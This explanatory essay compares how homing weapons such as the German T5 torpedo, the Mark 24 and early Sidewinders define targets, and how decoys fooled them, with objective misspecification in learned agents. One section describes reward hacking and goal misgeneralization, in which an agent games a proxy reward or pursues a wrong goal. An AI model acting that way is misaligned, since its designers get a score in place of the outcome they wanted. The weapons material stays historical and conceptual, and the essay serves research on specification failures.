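# Target definitions in homing weapons and misspecified objectives in learned agents

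## How a homing weapon is told what to attack

A homing weapon is a missile, torpedo or bomb that uses an onboard sensor to steer itself to its target. In 1916 the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. came up with an "electric dog" that chased light, and promised that it would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Homing missiles became more important after the Second World War because they can deal with moving targets. A missile that navigates by its own motion sensors can reach known coordinates, but an aircraft may turn after the launch. The missile then needs new measurements of the aircraft's position, which improve as it gets closer (Palumbo, *Guest Editor's Introduction* to a journal issue on missile guidance, 2010).

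A gunner chooses a place and time, and the shell lands there regardless of what is there. A weapon that finds its own target instead needs a description of what to attack. Richard Moyes makes this distinction in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that scrutinizes the development and use of weapons. He writes that some weapons apply force to a "where and when" and others to a "what". Landmines, naval mines and certain guided missiles attack a "what", striking when their sensor readings match a pattern that people set beforehand.

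### The homing loop

The *seeker* is the part of a homing weapon that senses a target and produces the steering signal. Its receiver may detect radio waves, infrared, reflected laser light, sound or visible light. In passive homing, the seeker receives energy that the target gives off, such as engine heat or propeller noise. In active homing, the weapon also carries a transmitter and receives the echo of its own signal. In semi-active homing, a transmitter elsewhere, usually at the launching point, illuminates the target and the seeker receives the reflection.

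These arrangements differ in what determines the target. Palumbo notes that in a semi-active system the illuminating source largely determines it. A crew usually controls that source. A passive seeker depends much more on its own description of the target. *Guidance and Control*, a chapter of a US naval weapons textbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists two disadvantages of passive homing: it is susceptible to decoys, and it needs "a certain amount of cooperation from the enemy". A ship can withhold that cooperation by stopping its engines.

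The receiver measures physical quantities, such as the amount of heat coming from a given direction. It cannot directly measure whether something is an enemy destroyer, so the designers choose a *proxy feature*, a measurable property that stands in for membership of the group they care about. The FAS chapter describes homing more generally as a reaction to "some distinguishing feature of the target". The type of sensor limits which features the designers can use. A passive seeker measures direction but does not readily give distance or closing speed, while an active seeker can often measure all three. In Moyes's simpler example, a mine's only sensor is a pressure plate, so its designers can describe a target only in terms of pressure.

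A measurement must also pass any *gates*, which are limits on when or where the seeker may accept a target, such as a minimum run before it switches on, a depth, or a window of range. Some gates are built into the weapon and others are part of the crew's drill. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons (US Department of Defense, 2023), describes homing munitions that lock on only after launch. Their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the only objects in the seeker's "acquisition basket", roughly the area in which it can find a target, are the chosen targets when it switches on. Such a seeker need not store which ships the crew chose, because the crew can convey that choice through only the direction and time of launch.

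The seeker next checks whether a measurement inside the gate meets the *target definition*, the measurable conditions under which the weapon system treats something as a valid target. If it does, the seeker accepts the measurement's source as the target, which engineers call acquisition or lock-on. Some short-range missiles must acquire the target before launch, which lets the crew compare the seeker's target with the one they chose. Others fly towards a predicted position and acquire the target on the way.

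Once the seeker has accepted an object, it keeps the object in view by measuring the angle between its own pointing direction and the object, and turning to shrink that angle. The weapon then steers, very often by a rule called proportional navigation, which Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010) derive in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*. The rule sets the weapon's sideways acceleration in proportion to the closing speed and the rate at which the line of sight to the object rotates. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the weapon and the object are on a collision course. At the end, a fuze sets off the warhead close to the object, or the missile hits it.

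Because the loop runs on feedback, it tolerates a good deal of error in aim. Palumbo and colleagues mention noisy measurements, unexpected manoeuvres by the target and wrong assumptions about the missile's own response. Feedback cannot correct a mistake about which object to attack, because the steering rule takes in an angular rate and a speed and has no term for what the object is. Unless the seeker repeats its acceptance test during the approach, a well-made missile that has accepted the wrong object will hit it, and better engineering in the later steps only makes that more certain.

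### The intended class and the target definition

Let T be the *intended class*, the set of objects that the designers and users want the weapon to attack, such as tanks or enemy submarines. Let S be the target definition, which is a region in the space of measured features rather than a set of objects. If a seeker measures two features, such as warmth and apparent size, then each object it detects corresponds to a point on a plane, and S is a region of that plane.

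To compare the two, we can write m(x) for the measurements the seeker takes of an object x. The weapon accepts x when m(x) lies in S. We can then say for short that x is "in S", but m(x) depends on circumstances as well as on x. A tank seen from behind with its engine running gives different measurements from the same tank seen from the front after a night in the rain, so a tank can be in S at one time and outside it at another.

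The weapon can therefore make two kinds of error. It can attack an object that is in S but not in T, such as a fishing boat whose noise falls within the limits set for a warship. This is a *wrong-target engagement*, an attack on an object that meets the target definition but lies outside the intended class. The weapon can also pass by an object that is in T but not in S, such as a submarine lying silent on the seabed. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, respectively.

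Moyes draws almost the same picture, with one circle for the intended targets and another for whatever matches the weapon's conditions. An anti-personnel landmine, for example, might go off under any weight above 10 kilograms, so farmers, cattle and cars can trigger it as well as soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, so fewer things would set it off. Moyes calls the conditions "only an approximation of intent", and the mismatch becomes more apparent as the weapon encounters a greater number and variety of objects.

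Article 36 and others in the arms-control debate call the sensed pattern that triggers an attack a *target profile*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) builds its definition of autonomous weapons around the term. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that apply force when sensor readings fit a generalized profile, such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already defined. Many homing missiles therefore fall outside this definition, although they also have a target definition that can be wrong.

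People wrote a weapon's S whichever side of that line it falls on. A UN expert group recognizes this in its draft characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, the *Rolling Text* (2025), under which a system can still qualify when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". *Target Selection by Machines*, the Lieber Institute's legal analysis of that draft, says that before launch humans choose the criteria for a category of targets, construct the profile, and set how confident a match must be. Two weapons with the same profile but different confidence thresholds have different target definitions.

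T may differ between a weapon's designer and its user. A designer wants a weapon that attacks tanks, while a commander wants it to attack the tanks in one valley this morning and not the friendly tanks behind them. The Department of Defense directive makes this distinction by counting a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, as a "specific target group". Gates and procedures have to narrow the designer's class to the commander's group. When they fail, a missile can hit a friendly tank that satisfied both S and the designer's idea of T.

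The directive also classes decoys and spoofing among the causes of "failure", alongside malfunctions and coding errors. That makes sense for a safety office, which has to reduce unintended engagements whatever their cause. For understanding target definitions it is too coarse. A seeker with a broken circuit does not do what its designers built it to do, while a seeker that accepts a decoy does exactly that. (The wording may not last: a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the site Just Security.)

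### Why S and T agree on a test range

A test can show that S and T include the same objects from those present, but not that they are the same set. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of design, training or testing and those of use, and it is common in war.

Engineers define the target of a hypothetical anti-tank seeker as a patch that is warmer than its surroundings by a set margin and about as large as an engine compartment. They test the seeker on a range with 50 objects. It is later used in the field, where 100 objects are within its reach.

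| Object | On the range | In the field | Does the seeker accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, engine running | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Tank, engine cold | 0 | 8 | No |
| Lorry, engine running | 0 | 25 | Yes |
| Burning wreckage | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Cold rocks, sheds and hulks | 30 | 50 | No |

On the range, the seeker accepts all 20 tanks and nothing else. In the field, with S and T unchanged, it accepts 42 objects, only 12 of which are tanks. The other 30 are in S but not in T. The seeker also misses 8 tanks, which are in T but not in S. If the weapon attacks one of the accepted objects at random, its chance of hitting a tank is 12 in 42, or 2 in 7.

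The range had no lorries on it, so tests there could not have revealed the problem. Moyes warns against testing a heat-based seeker only on armoured vehicles and then telling a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. He also points out that for a weapon with a single shot, the odds of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

Suppose the users add a gate that keeps the seeker off until it has passed the road. Beyond the road are 10 of the running tanks, 5 of the lorries and all 5 fires. Half of the 20 accepted objects are now tanks, but the weapon misses 10 tanks, up from 8. The engineers could then add a *rejection rule*, a condition in the target definition that excludes known decoys or backgrounds. A rule that rejects any patch hotter than an engine normally runs would remove the 5 fires, but also one tank with an overheating engine.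 Of the 14 objects still accepted, 9 would be tanks, about 64 per cent, and the weapon would miss 11 tanks.

The engineers could instead have lowered the original seeker's warmth margin to catch the cold tanks. If that brings in 6 of the 8, along with 20 sun-warmed rocks, the seeker accepts 68 objects, of which 18, or about 26 per cent, are tanks. With the same sensor and the same feature, reducing one kind of error increases the other. To reduce both, the engineers would need to measure something else.

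The example so far assumes that nobody is trying to fool the seeker. A *decoy* is an object or signal made to satisfy the target definition without belonging to the intended class. If the enemy sets out 42 heaters of the right size among the original 100 objects, the number of accepted objects doubles to 84 and the chance of hitting a tank falls to 1 in 7. Unlike the lorries, which were in S by accident, the heaters were put in the field because they are in S. This makes an opponent worse than ordinary distribution shift, because an enemy who has worked out roughly where S lies starts to change the objects in the field in response.

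### Stated objectives and learned goals

People who build learned agents also have to put what they want into measurable form. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward that its designers chose. That reward is usually a proxy, or stand-in, for what the designers want. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists driving, robotics and games as areas where rewards rely on proxies. Three terms describe what can go wrong, and each has a rough counterpart in the seeker.

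*Objective misspecification* means that a stated objective or reward ranks outcomes differently from what its designers want. Suppose a bus company judges drivers only by whether they reach the terminus on time. A driver who leaves passengers standing at the stops and arrives on time ranks above one who picks everybody up and arrives three minutes late. This ranking is wrong even if no driver cheats. In seeker terms, the engineers have defined S incorrectly, and both errors are present from the start, since the punctual bus that left passengers behind is in S but not in T, and the late bus that picked everybody up is in T but not in S.

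*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on the intended one. For example, a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, and one of them learns to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. This resembles the first seeker error, in which an object is in S but not in T. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its first formal definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers another, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour but can stop doing so under optimization, a problem similar to the one on the test range. Reward hacking only partly resembles a decoy, because an enemy makes the decoy and puts it in the missile's way, while a learned agent finds the exploit itself, as the call-centre worker did.

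*Goal misgeneralization* means competently pursuing, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Suppose a shopper buys the household's coffee every week, and it has always come in a red tin. When the roaster changes the tin to blue, the shopper comes home with a red tin of cocoa, even though the instruction, "buy coffee", was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, gave the first demonstrations of the effect and stresses that the agent keeps its abilities when conditions change but no longer pursues the right goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with incompetence outside the training conditions. A torpedo that homes perfectly on a noisemaker is closer to goal misgeneralization, while one that runs in circles is incompetent.

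This case resembles the move from the range to the field. The red tin of cocoa is in S but not in T, the blue tin of coffee is in T but not in S, and neither error could show up while all the coffee came in red tins. With a seeker whose thresholds are set by hand, there are only two things to compare, what people wanted and what they wrote down. A trained agent adds a third, the goal it acquired in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes this distinction in its subtitle, which says that correct specifications "aren't enough for correct goals". A hand-built seeker has no exact equivalent of this learned goal, but a seeker that learns its target definition from examples may well have one.

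The weapons and the learned agents can be compared by asking what people wanted, what they specified, what else satisfied the specification, and what they changed. In the case of the invented seeker, people wanted to attack tanks and specified a warm patch of a certain size. Lorries, fires and heaters also satisfied that specification, so people added a gate and a rejection rule. What people wanted can be the hardest to establish from a historical record, because the specification survives in drawings and circuits but there may be no record of the intention. The changes are often the best evidence, because a new rejection rule strongly suggests which objects the seeker had been wrongly accepting.

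If torpedoes and learned agents use similar solutions, that is not evidence that either field influenced the other, because people who face the same problem can find the same solution independently. A claim of influence would need a citation, a shared engineer or a memorandum. Horowitz and Kahn hold that the debates over autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety "are about different problems". They are writing about regulation, where the argument is about how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They may be right about that, but both kinds of system could still fail because of a gap between S and T.

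## Torpedoes that homed on propeller noise

In September 1943 German U-boats began firing a torpedo that homed on the noise of ships' propellers. The German navy called it the T5, or *Zaunkönig* (wren), and the British called it the Gnat. It was meant to hit Allied escorts, the destroyers, frigates and corvettes that guarded merchant convoys. An ordinary torpedo runs straight towards its target's predicted position. Escorts were hard to hit this way because they were small, fast and often headed directly at the U-boat. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a history by US Navy analysts hosted by ibiblio, explains that homing cancelled these advantages. A faster ship is louder, so a torpedo with hydrophones (underwater microphones) can detect it from further away.

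The T5's slower predecessor, the T4, was better suited to attacking merchant ships. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1943), the war diary of the U-boat command, describes a trial early that year in which six boats carried two T4s each. They fired three, and two hit freighters. The T5 was due at the beginning of 1944, but the head of the navy moved the date forward to 1 August 1943 because the U-boats needed a defence against the escorts. The factories had 80 torpedoes ready by then. The staff acknowledged that skipping the normal course of tests was "a great risk".

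### Steering towards the louder side

A U-boat crew fired the T5 much like any other torpedo, on a straight course meant to meet the target. A gyroscope held that course until the seeker took over. In the T5s that the US Navy captured with the submarine U-505 in June 1944, the seeker had two hydrophones in the nose, one pointing 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right. An amplifier switched between them 108 times a second, and the circuit compared the two signals. If the left signal was stronger by about 2 or 3 decibels, the rudder swung hard left.

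The torpedo's next move depended on a switch that the crew set before firing. On the setting for an approaching ship, the rudder stayed over until the right-hand signal was stronger by the same margin. On the setting for a retreating ship, the torpedo returned to its original course if it lost the signal for several seconds. On either setting, it weaved towards the noise and tended to hit the ship near the stern.

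The noise came from cavitation, the forming and collapsing of bubbles around a fast-turning propeller. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the designers chose a frequency of around 24.5 kilohertz to match an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots. The American analysts measured the torpedo's greatest sensitivity at about 27.5 kilohertz. The target definition, S, was therefore roughly any sound source near those frequencies that stood out above the torpedo's own noise and was stronger on one side than the other.

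Nothing in S distinguished an escort from other ships. By the end of the war the American analysts had counted 51 probable T5 hits, 19 of them on merchant ships. The designers intended the T5 to hit escorts, but few U-boat captains would have regretted hitting a merchant ship, so the users' intended class of targets included both.

An escort could also drop out of S by slowing down. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 made a ship quiet enough to cut the torpedo's homing range to about a fifth. But the slower escort was an easier target for the ordinary torpedoes that U-boats still carried.

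### Protecting the boat that fired

A U-boat has propellers too. To keep the T5 from homing on the boat that had just fired it, the designers added a gate: the torpedo ran straight for about 400 metres before the hydrophones could control the rudder. (That is the figure in the German diary. The Americans worked out 500 metres from a captured firing table.)

The length of this run was a compromise, because a longer one would have taken the torpedo further from the boat before homing began but prevented the crew from attacking nearby ships. After the first battle, the command found that crews had mostly fired from around 3,000 metres and had not needed such a short run. It asked for an adjustable run, with a setting of about 800 metres that would let the boat stay safely on the surface.

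The gate depended on distance, not on the source of the noise. Once the straight run was over, the boat's own propellers could satisfy S as well as an escort's could. The evidence that torpedoes actually came back is weak. One reportedly forced U-862 to crash-dive. Llewellyn Jones's account of U-198's patrol along the African coast describes a homing torpedo that circled back on 5 August 1944 and exploded close enough to cause slight damage. Some histories suggest that U-972 was sunk by its own torpedo, but nobody has confirmed this. Jones attributes the U-198 incident to a malfunction, in which case it is little evidence about the target definition, although a T5 in working order could have done the same.

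As a remedy, standing orders told crews to dive to 60 metres and stop the engines after firing, according to WW2DB, a Second World War database. Some accounts say this order came after the incidents with U-972 and U-862, but the diary entry for 24 September 1943 already required the boat to crash-dive, or to withdraw at a certain speed if it had fired only from the stern. The 60-metre figure may have been added later.

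Diving and stopping the engines protected the boat in different ways. With its engines stopped, the boat made hardly any propeller noise, so the seeker's measurements of it no longer fell within S. At 60 metres, it was also well below the torpedo, which ran near the surface and could home only to the left or right. The crew changed what the seeker could measure of their boat without altering the seeker or S, so the torpedo was still as dangerous to them if they forgot the drill.

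The crew's orders also contained other parts of the target definition. *Current Order No. 63 of November 43* (1943) required the officer of the watch to order a crash dive after firing if the captain was not on the bridge. It also forbade firing at a U-boat unless the crew had definitely identified it as an enemy, a distinction the seeker could not make.

### Twelve escorts claimed, three sunk

The command noted at once that having to dive was a disadvantage. Diving probably also kept crews from seeing what they had hit, though the command did not mention this. The *Torpedo Firing Report form typical of those used in 1939-1942* had spaces for the effect on the target, the height and appearance of the explosion, the time the ship took to sink and anything noticed in the U-boat. A crew on the surface could fill in all of these, but a crew diving to 60 metres would have had little to go on except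 sound.

An explosion was poor evidence that a T5 had hit its target. *German U-boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a British wartime intelligence summary, lists other things that might set off the torpedo: a ship's wake, a rough sea, a nearby depth charge, or its own unsteady sinking at the end of its run. The German staff also expected a small percentage of T5s to detonate by themselves.

The T5's first large test began on 20 September 1943, against the Atlantic convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. Seventeen boats carried four T5s each. The diary's table for the first night lists results such as "1 destroyer sunk" under the heading "Assumed", next to entries reading "Zaunkönig firing on destroyer". Four days later, the staff wrote that the boats had sunk seven destroyers that first night "with certainty".

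For the whole battle, they counted 24 shots and 13 certain hits, with 12 escorts sunk and three more probably sunk. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted the same escort figures from a Berlin news agency (*Convoy and U-Boats*, Greymouth Evening Star, 1943).

The convoys had in fact lost three escorts. A fourth, HMS Lagan, reached port under tow but was a total loss, according to familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*. The *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1944), from Navy Office, Melbourne, lists all four as estimated T5 casualties, while the American analysts attributed at least three to acoustic torpedoes. That makes three or four escorts hit in 24 shots, or about one in seven, whereas the command believed more than half had hit.

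The dive rule probably contributed to the inflated claims, but there is no direct proof, because the diary gives the claims without the evidence behind them. German claims were also too high where no T5 was involved. The Navy Office, Melbourne report compares the tonnage that the German navy and air force claimed to have sunk in the first half of 1944 with actual losses. The claims were at least 80 per cent too high in every month.

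The September battle is a slightly better test. The U-boat crews claimed to have sunk nine merchant ships but had sunk six, an overstatement of half. For escorts, the main targets of the T5, they claimed four times as many as they had sunk. One battle is a small sample, but we would expect this difference if crews who had dived were counting explosions as sinkings.

The error also affected how the command understood the battle. When the boats still met a strong escort after the first night, the staff assumed that the Allies had sent reinforcements to replace their losses. A simpler explanation is that most of the "sunk" destroyers were still there. The staff judged the new torpedo "entirely successful" based on a proxy for hits that was hardly better than the seeker's proxy for escorts.

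### Foxer and the louder noise

The Allies had expected a weapon like the T5, and British designers had worked out a countermeasure, Foxer, three months before the September attacks. A ship towed two noisemakers about 200 yards behind it and 100 yards apart. Each had metal pipes that clattered as water flowed past, an idea borrowed from acoustic minesweeping gear. The designers knew almost nothing about the German seeker, so they aimed to defeat most of the plausible designs. They asked for at least ten times the sound output of the towing ship.

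Foxer only had to satisfy S more strongly than the ship did, whether or not it sounded like a ship to a human listener. Aircraft later used decoy flares against heat-seeking missiles in the same way.

An example with invented levels shows why the extra noise mattered. Ten times the power is 10 decibels (dB) more, so let the ship measure 150 dB at 1 metre and the decoy 160 dB. If sound spreads equally in all directions, which is called spherical spreading, its level at a distance of r metres is lower by 20 log₁₀ r. The torpedo is 400 metres from the ship and 600 metres from the decoy:

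- Ship: 150 − 20 log₁₀ 400 = 150 − 52.04 = 97.96 dB
- Decoy: 160 − 20 log₁₀ 600 = 160 − 55.56 = 104.44 dB

The decoy is 1.5 times as far from the torpedo as the ship is, but it is still about 6.5 dB louder at the torpedo. A difference of 2 or 3 dB is enough to move the rudder, so if the ship is to the left and the decoy to the right, the torpedo turns right, towards the decoy. The ship would be louder only if the decoy were more than about 3.2 times as far away as the ship, or 1,265 metres in this case.

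A torpedo coming from directly ahead is harder to decoy. If the decoy is 200 metres behind the ship's propellers, the ship becomes the louder source once the torpedo is within about 90 metres of the propellers. The torpedo might also hit the hull on its way to the decoy. The US Navy therefore told its escorts to keep any U-boat at least 20 degrees off the bow.

The British used two noisemakers because the torpedo might be much less sensitive to sound from behind. After passing over a single noisemaker, it might go on to hit the ship ahead. A second noisemaker off to one side would draw it away again. The Americans judged that one was probably enough and easier to handle, so they issued a single noisemaker called FXR.

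The torpedoes from U-505 caused concern because their sensitivity to the rear was 42 dB below the maximum. In October 1944 the US Navy observed 20 homing runs with captured T5s and found that the FXR noisemaker still gave good protection. The torpedoes swung widely from side to side as they approached the noisemaker and never passed directly over it.

The analysts could not explain this until after the war. With ship noise, the rudder responded to a difference of 2 or 3 dB between the hydrophones. With the loud clatter of FXR, the difference had to be 12 dB or more, so the torpedo kept turning until the noisemaker was far off to one side. This is a small case of distribution shift, in which an unfamiliar sound changed how the seeker steered as well as what it steered towards. The change helped the Allies, although they had not designed FXR to cause it.

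### What the noisemakers cost and achieved

The noise that drew torpedoes away also interfered with the sonar that escorts needed to find U-boats. The action report *U.S.S. FLAHERTY (DE-135)*, from an American destroyer escort, describes a hunt in which another ship's FXR noisemaker was "drowning out echoes". The towline also made an escort harder to manoeuvre, and a U-boat could hear the noisemaker from a long way off. The British fitted a whole escort group with twin Foxers within 17 days of the first reported casualty, but some escorts left the gear unused for a considerable time.

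A commonly quoted total for the war is about 650 T5s fired and 77 ships sunk, a success rate of around 12 per cent. NavWeaps gives a similar figure of 640 torpedoes used. The number of sinkings is less certain. Some accounts give 77 as the number of hits, and the 51 probable hits in the American count would mean only about 29 ships sunk. The analysts who made that count lacked complete German records and usually learned of a torpedo only when it hit something.

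Before any escort towed a Foxer, about six in seven of the T5s fired in the September battle failed to hit an escort, so Foxer does not necessarily explain the other 88 per cent. The analysts also thought that many T5s were duds.

The Allies' own figures are not enough to work out how much protection a noisemaker gave. Of the 32 anti-submarine ships hit, seven were towing one, and none of the seven had the full British pair. We would also need to know how often crews fired T5s at ships towing a noisemaker, and the Allies had no record of most of the misses.

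The Germans seem to have responded first by giving crews another instruction. The history on ibiblio mentions reported orders not to fire a T5 near a noisemaker unless the U-boat was almost in the target's wake. If crews obeyed, Foxer protected some ships by keeping U-boats from firing at all.

German engineers also changed how the torpedo responded to noise. The T11, or Zaunkönig II, was meant to be less affected by Foxer. U-534 had some aboard when British aircraft sank it in May 1945, but the war ended before any U-boat used the T11 in combat, so there is no battle record to show whether the redesign worked.

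After the war the US Navy replaced its noisemakers, which produced noise over a wide band, with Fanfare, a towed decoy that sounded similar to a ship's propeller. A decoy might need to imitate a propeller this closely to fool a seeker with a rule for rejecting clatter, but not to fool one that simply steered towards the louder side.

### A depth limit in the American torpedo

The United States had a homing torpedo in service four months before the September battle. The Mark 24 was a small torpedo that aircraft dropped against submarines, and the US Navy called it a mine to keep its purpose secret. It also homed on propeller noise, which created a similar problem because there might be many friendly ships near a submarine, and their propellers were often louder.

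The designers dealt with much of this inside the weapon. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes four hydrophones spaced around the middle of the body, on the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked some of the sound from the far side, so comparing opposite hydrophones gave a direction in both planes. The torpedo ran at a fixed depth until it picked up a strong enough signal, and then steered towards it. If it rose above about 40 feet, the depth control took over again and kept it from following the noise to the surface. (WW2DB gives the limit as 30 feet.)

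This depth ceiling suited the intended class well, because submarines can go deeper than 40 feet and surface ships cannot. It also excluded submarines on the surface, but aircrews could accept that because a submarine under attack usually dived. In June 1944 aircraft from the carrier USS Bogue found the Japanese submarine I-52 on the surface and dropped depth charges. I-52 dived, which brought it within the Mark 24's reach, and the aircraft dropped two Mark 24s and sank it. A U-boat, by contrast, could escape the T5 by diving. In all, aircraft launched about 204 Mark 24s at submarines and sank 37 submarines with them.

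The T5's designers could not have copied the ceiling, because their targets were on the surface. A lower depth limit could have protected a U-boat only after it dived, since on the surface it was at the same depth as the escorts.

American submarines did use a torpedo with a lower depth limit, the Mark 27, which they fired at escorts while submerged. It was a slightly modified Mark 24, with a floor switch in place of the ceiling switch to keep it from attacking the submarine that fired it. It homed the same way as the Mark 24 but was meant to hit surface ships instead of submarines. Crews fired 106 of them in the war, and 33 hit, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine.

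The Allies did not rely on the ceiling alone to protect their ships from the Mark 24, nicknamed Fido. They also barred aircraft from dropping homing torpedoes while working with surface vessels that were hunting submarines. Accidents still happened, and a homing torpedo once pursued the British carrier HMS Biter.

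## Heat-seeking missiles and decoy flares

After the Second World War, missile designers began to use heat as a proxy feature for aircraft, much as torpedo designers had used propeller noise for ships. Jet engines are hot, so they give off infrared radiation, which has longer wavelengths than visible light and which people feel as warmth. Homing on this radiation is passive, so it does not alert the pilot. White (2012) notes in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, an introductory US Navy text, that the first sign of danger may be the flash of a missile.

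The US Navy had not asked for the AIM-9 Sidewinder, the best-known heat-seeking missile. Its weapons bureaus wanted a large radar-guided missile to shoot down bombers, but William McLean, who worked at the Navy's test station at China Lake, California, wanted something small and simple enough for the fighters already in service. Young's history of the missile, *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (2021), dates the first successful firing to September 1953 and full deployment on aircraft carriers to July 1956.

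### Finding a hot spot with a spinning disk

An early heat-seeker had a single detector, which measured how much infrared reached it but not where it came from. To find the direction, the designers put a small spinning disk, or *reticle*, in front of the detector. In the simplest version, half of the disk is clear and half is opaque, and a telescope focuses an image of the scene onto it. When a hot spot is off to one side, its radiation reaches the detector only while the clear half passes over the spot.

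The timing of this signal shows which direction the hot spot is in. Suppose the disk turns clockwise once every 10 milliseconds, and a hot spot directly above the centre gives its strongest signal at the start of each turn. If the signal peaks 2.5 milliseconds later, the hot spot is a quarter of the way round, directly to the right. The seeker then turns its telescope to the right until the hot spot is in the centre. The missile steers by how fast the telescope has to turn, which is the line-of-sight rate used in proportional navigation.

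At this stage the target definition, S, was any hot spot bright enough to detect. Wally Schirra, a Navy pilot who later became an astronaut, remembered visiting the laboratory and watching the seeker follow his cigarette. He also flew many of the early tests. According to This Day in Aviation's *11 September 1953*, a Sidewinder once came back at him, and he needed skill and luck to evade it.

### Clouds, the sun and hot ground

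Sunlit clouds and terrain often give off far more infrared than a distant aircraft does, but they also cover much more of the view. The designers used this difference in size to suppress the signal from clouds and terrain. They divided the clear half of the disk into alternating clear and opaque spokes, each about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft. The other half often let through 50 per cent of the radiation across its whole area.

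As the spokes sweep over a small hot spot, its radiation flickers. In White's example, a disk with five spokes in one half turns 100 times a second and makes the spot flicker at 1,000 cycles a second. The flicker stops while the plain half passes over the spot, so the timing of the flicker gives the spot's direction. An electronic filter lets through only signals near the flicker frequency.

A cloud covers several spokes at once, so some of its radiation always gets through and some is always blocked. In an invented example, an aircraft sends the seeker 10 units of radiation and a cloud sends 200. The signal from the aircraft swings between 0 and 10. About half of the cloud's radiation gets through at any moment, so its signal might vary only between 98 and 102. The cloud is 20 times as bright, but its signal varies by 4 units and the aircraft's varies by 10.

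With the spokes, the designers had therefore built a rule for rejecting large backgrounds into the optics. To satisfy S, a hot spot now had to be small as well as bright. White notes that a large background still produces some signal, but much less than the same radiation would produce from a single point.

The sun was a harder case because it is both compact and extremely bright. Young writes that the first Sidewinder, the AIM-9B, could track the sun if the pilot fired at the wrong angle, and that clouds behind the target made conditions worse. Over Vietnam, heat sources on the ground often drew the missiles away from enemy fighters. A fire or a patch of hot ground could presumably give the seeker much the same measurements as a distant engine. Like the lorries in the invented anti-tank example, these objects were in S by accident.

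S also left out many enemy aircraft. The early detectors responded to short infrared wavelengths, which an engine's hot metal parts emit strongly but the exhaust plume and the aircraft's skin hardly emit. On most jets those parts are visible only from around the tail, so S usually excluded a fighter flying straight at the missile, even though the fighter belonged to the intended class, T.

### Why a falling flare could win

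A decoy flare is a small, very hot firework that an aircraft ejects to draw a missile away. Flares worked against early seekers in large part because a target at the centre of the disk produced no flicker and therefore no signal. This suited steering, since a centred target needs no correction. White calls this point a null. Away from the centre, the signal grew stronger up to a maximum and then weakened towards the edge of the view.

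Suppose the seeker is holding an aircraft near the null when the aircraft releases a flare. At first both are in the centre of the view. As the flare falls behind, it moves into the more sensitive part of the view and produces almost all of the signal, because the aircraft is still near the null. So the telescope starts to turn towards the flare.

That turn takes the aircraft off centre on the other side, and its signal begins to pull the telescope back. The telescope settles where the two pulls are equal. In a simple model, each source's pull is its brightness multiplied by its distance from the centre, up to a maximum at 1 degree. Let the flare be four times as bright as the aircraft, and let them be d degrees apart. If the aircraft is a degrees from the centre, the flare is d − a degrees away on the other side, and the pulls are equal when:

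a = 4(d − a), so a = 0.8d

When the aircraft and flare are 1 degree apart, the aircraft is 0.8 degrees from the centre of the telescope's view and the flare is 0.2 degrees from it. When they are 1.25 degrees apart, the aircraft is 1 degree from the centre, where its pull on the telescope is strongest. If they separate further, that pull starts to weaken and the telescope swings the rest of the way to the flare. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, so they cannot find the aircraft once it has left the view.

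The seeker in this model follows a weighted average of the positions of the flare and the aircraft until only one remains, rather than comparing the two and picking one. Foxer had likewise worked by being louder than the ship that towed it.

In American tests, flares very reliably decoyed seekers that had no rule for rejecting them. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974), a declassified US Air Force report, describes flights that began in December 1970. A fighter carried the guidance units of two missiles, the American Falcon and the Soviet Atoll, a near copy of the Sidewinder. A B-52 bomber flying one or five miles ahead dropped one, two or three flares and then turned away. The flares decoyed the guidance units in every valid attempt except one, in which a single flare burned less brightly than usual.

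The flares were several times as bright as the bomber in both missiles' wavelength bands, so this was an easy test for the flares. Because the guidance units stayed attached to the fighter, the tests also did not reproduce the rapid approach of a real missile. In another part of the programme, the Air Force tried an infrared countermeasure device against the Atoll and the Sidewinder. The device drew the Atoll away more quickly than the Sidewinder because the Atoll's tracker could turn faster.

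### Decoys before the Sidewinder

The US Navy foresaw this weakness before the Sidewinder existed. In October 1943, a month after the T5's first battle, its Naval Research Laboratory was measuring infrared decoys to protect ships from bombs that could home on their heat. Saunders, Smith and Fox (1950), in *Nonelectronic Countermeasures for Infrared Guided Missiles, Part I*, used an American bomb seeker called the Dove to work out how a ship might protect itself against an enemy version.

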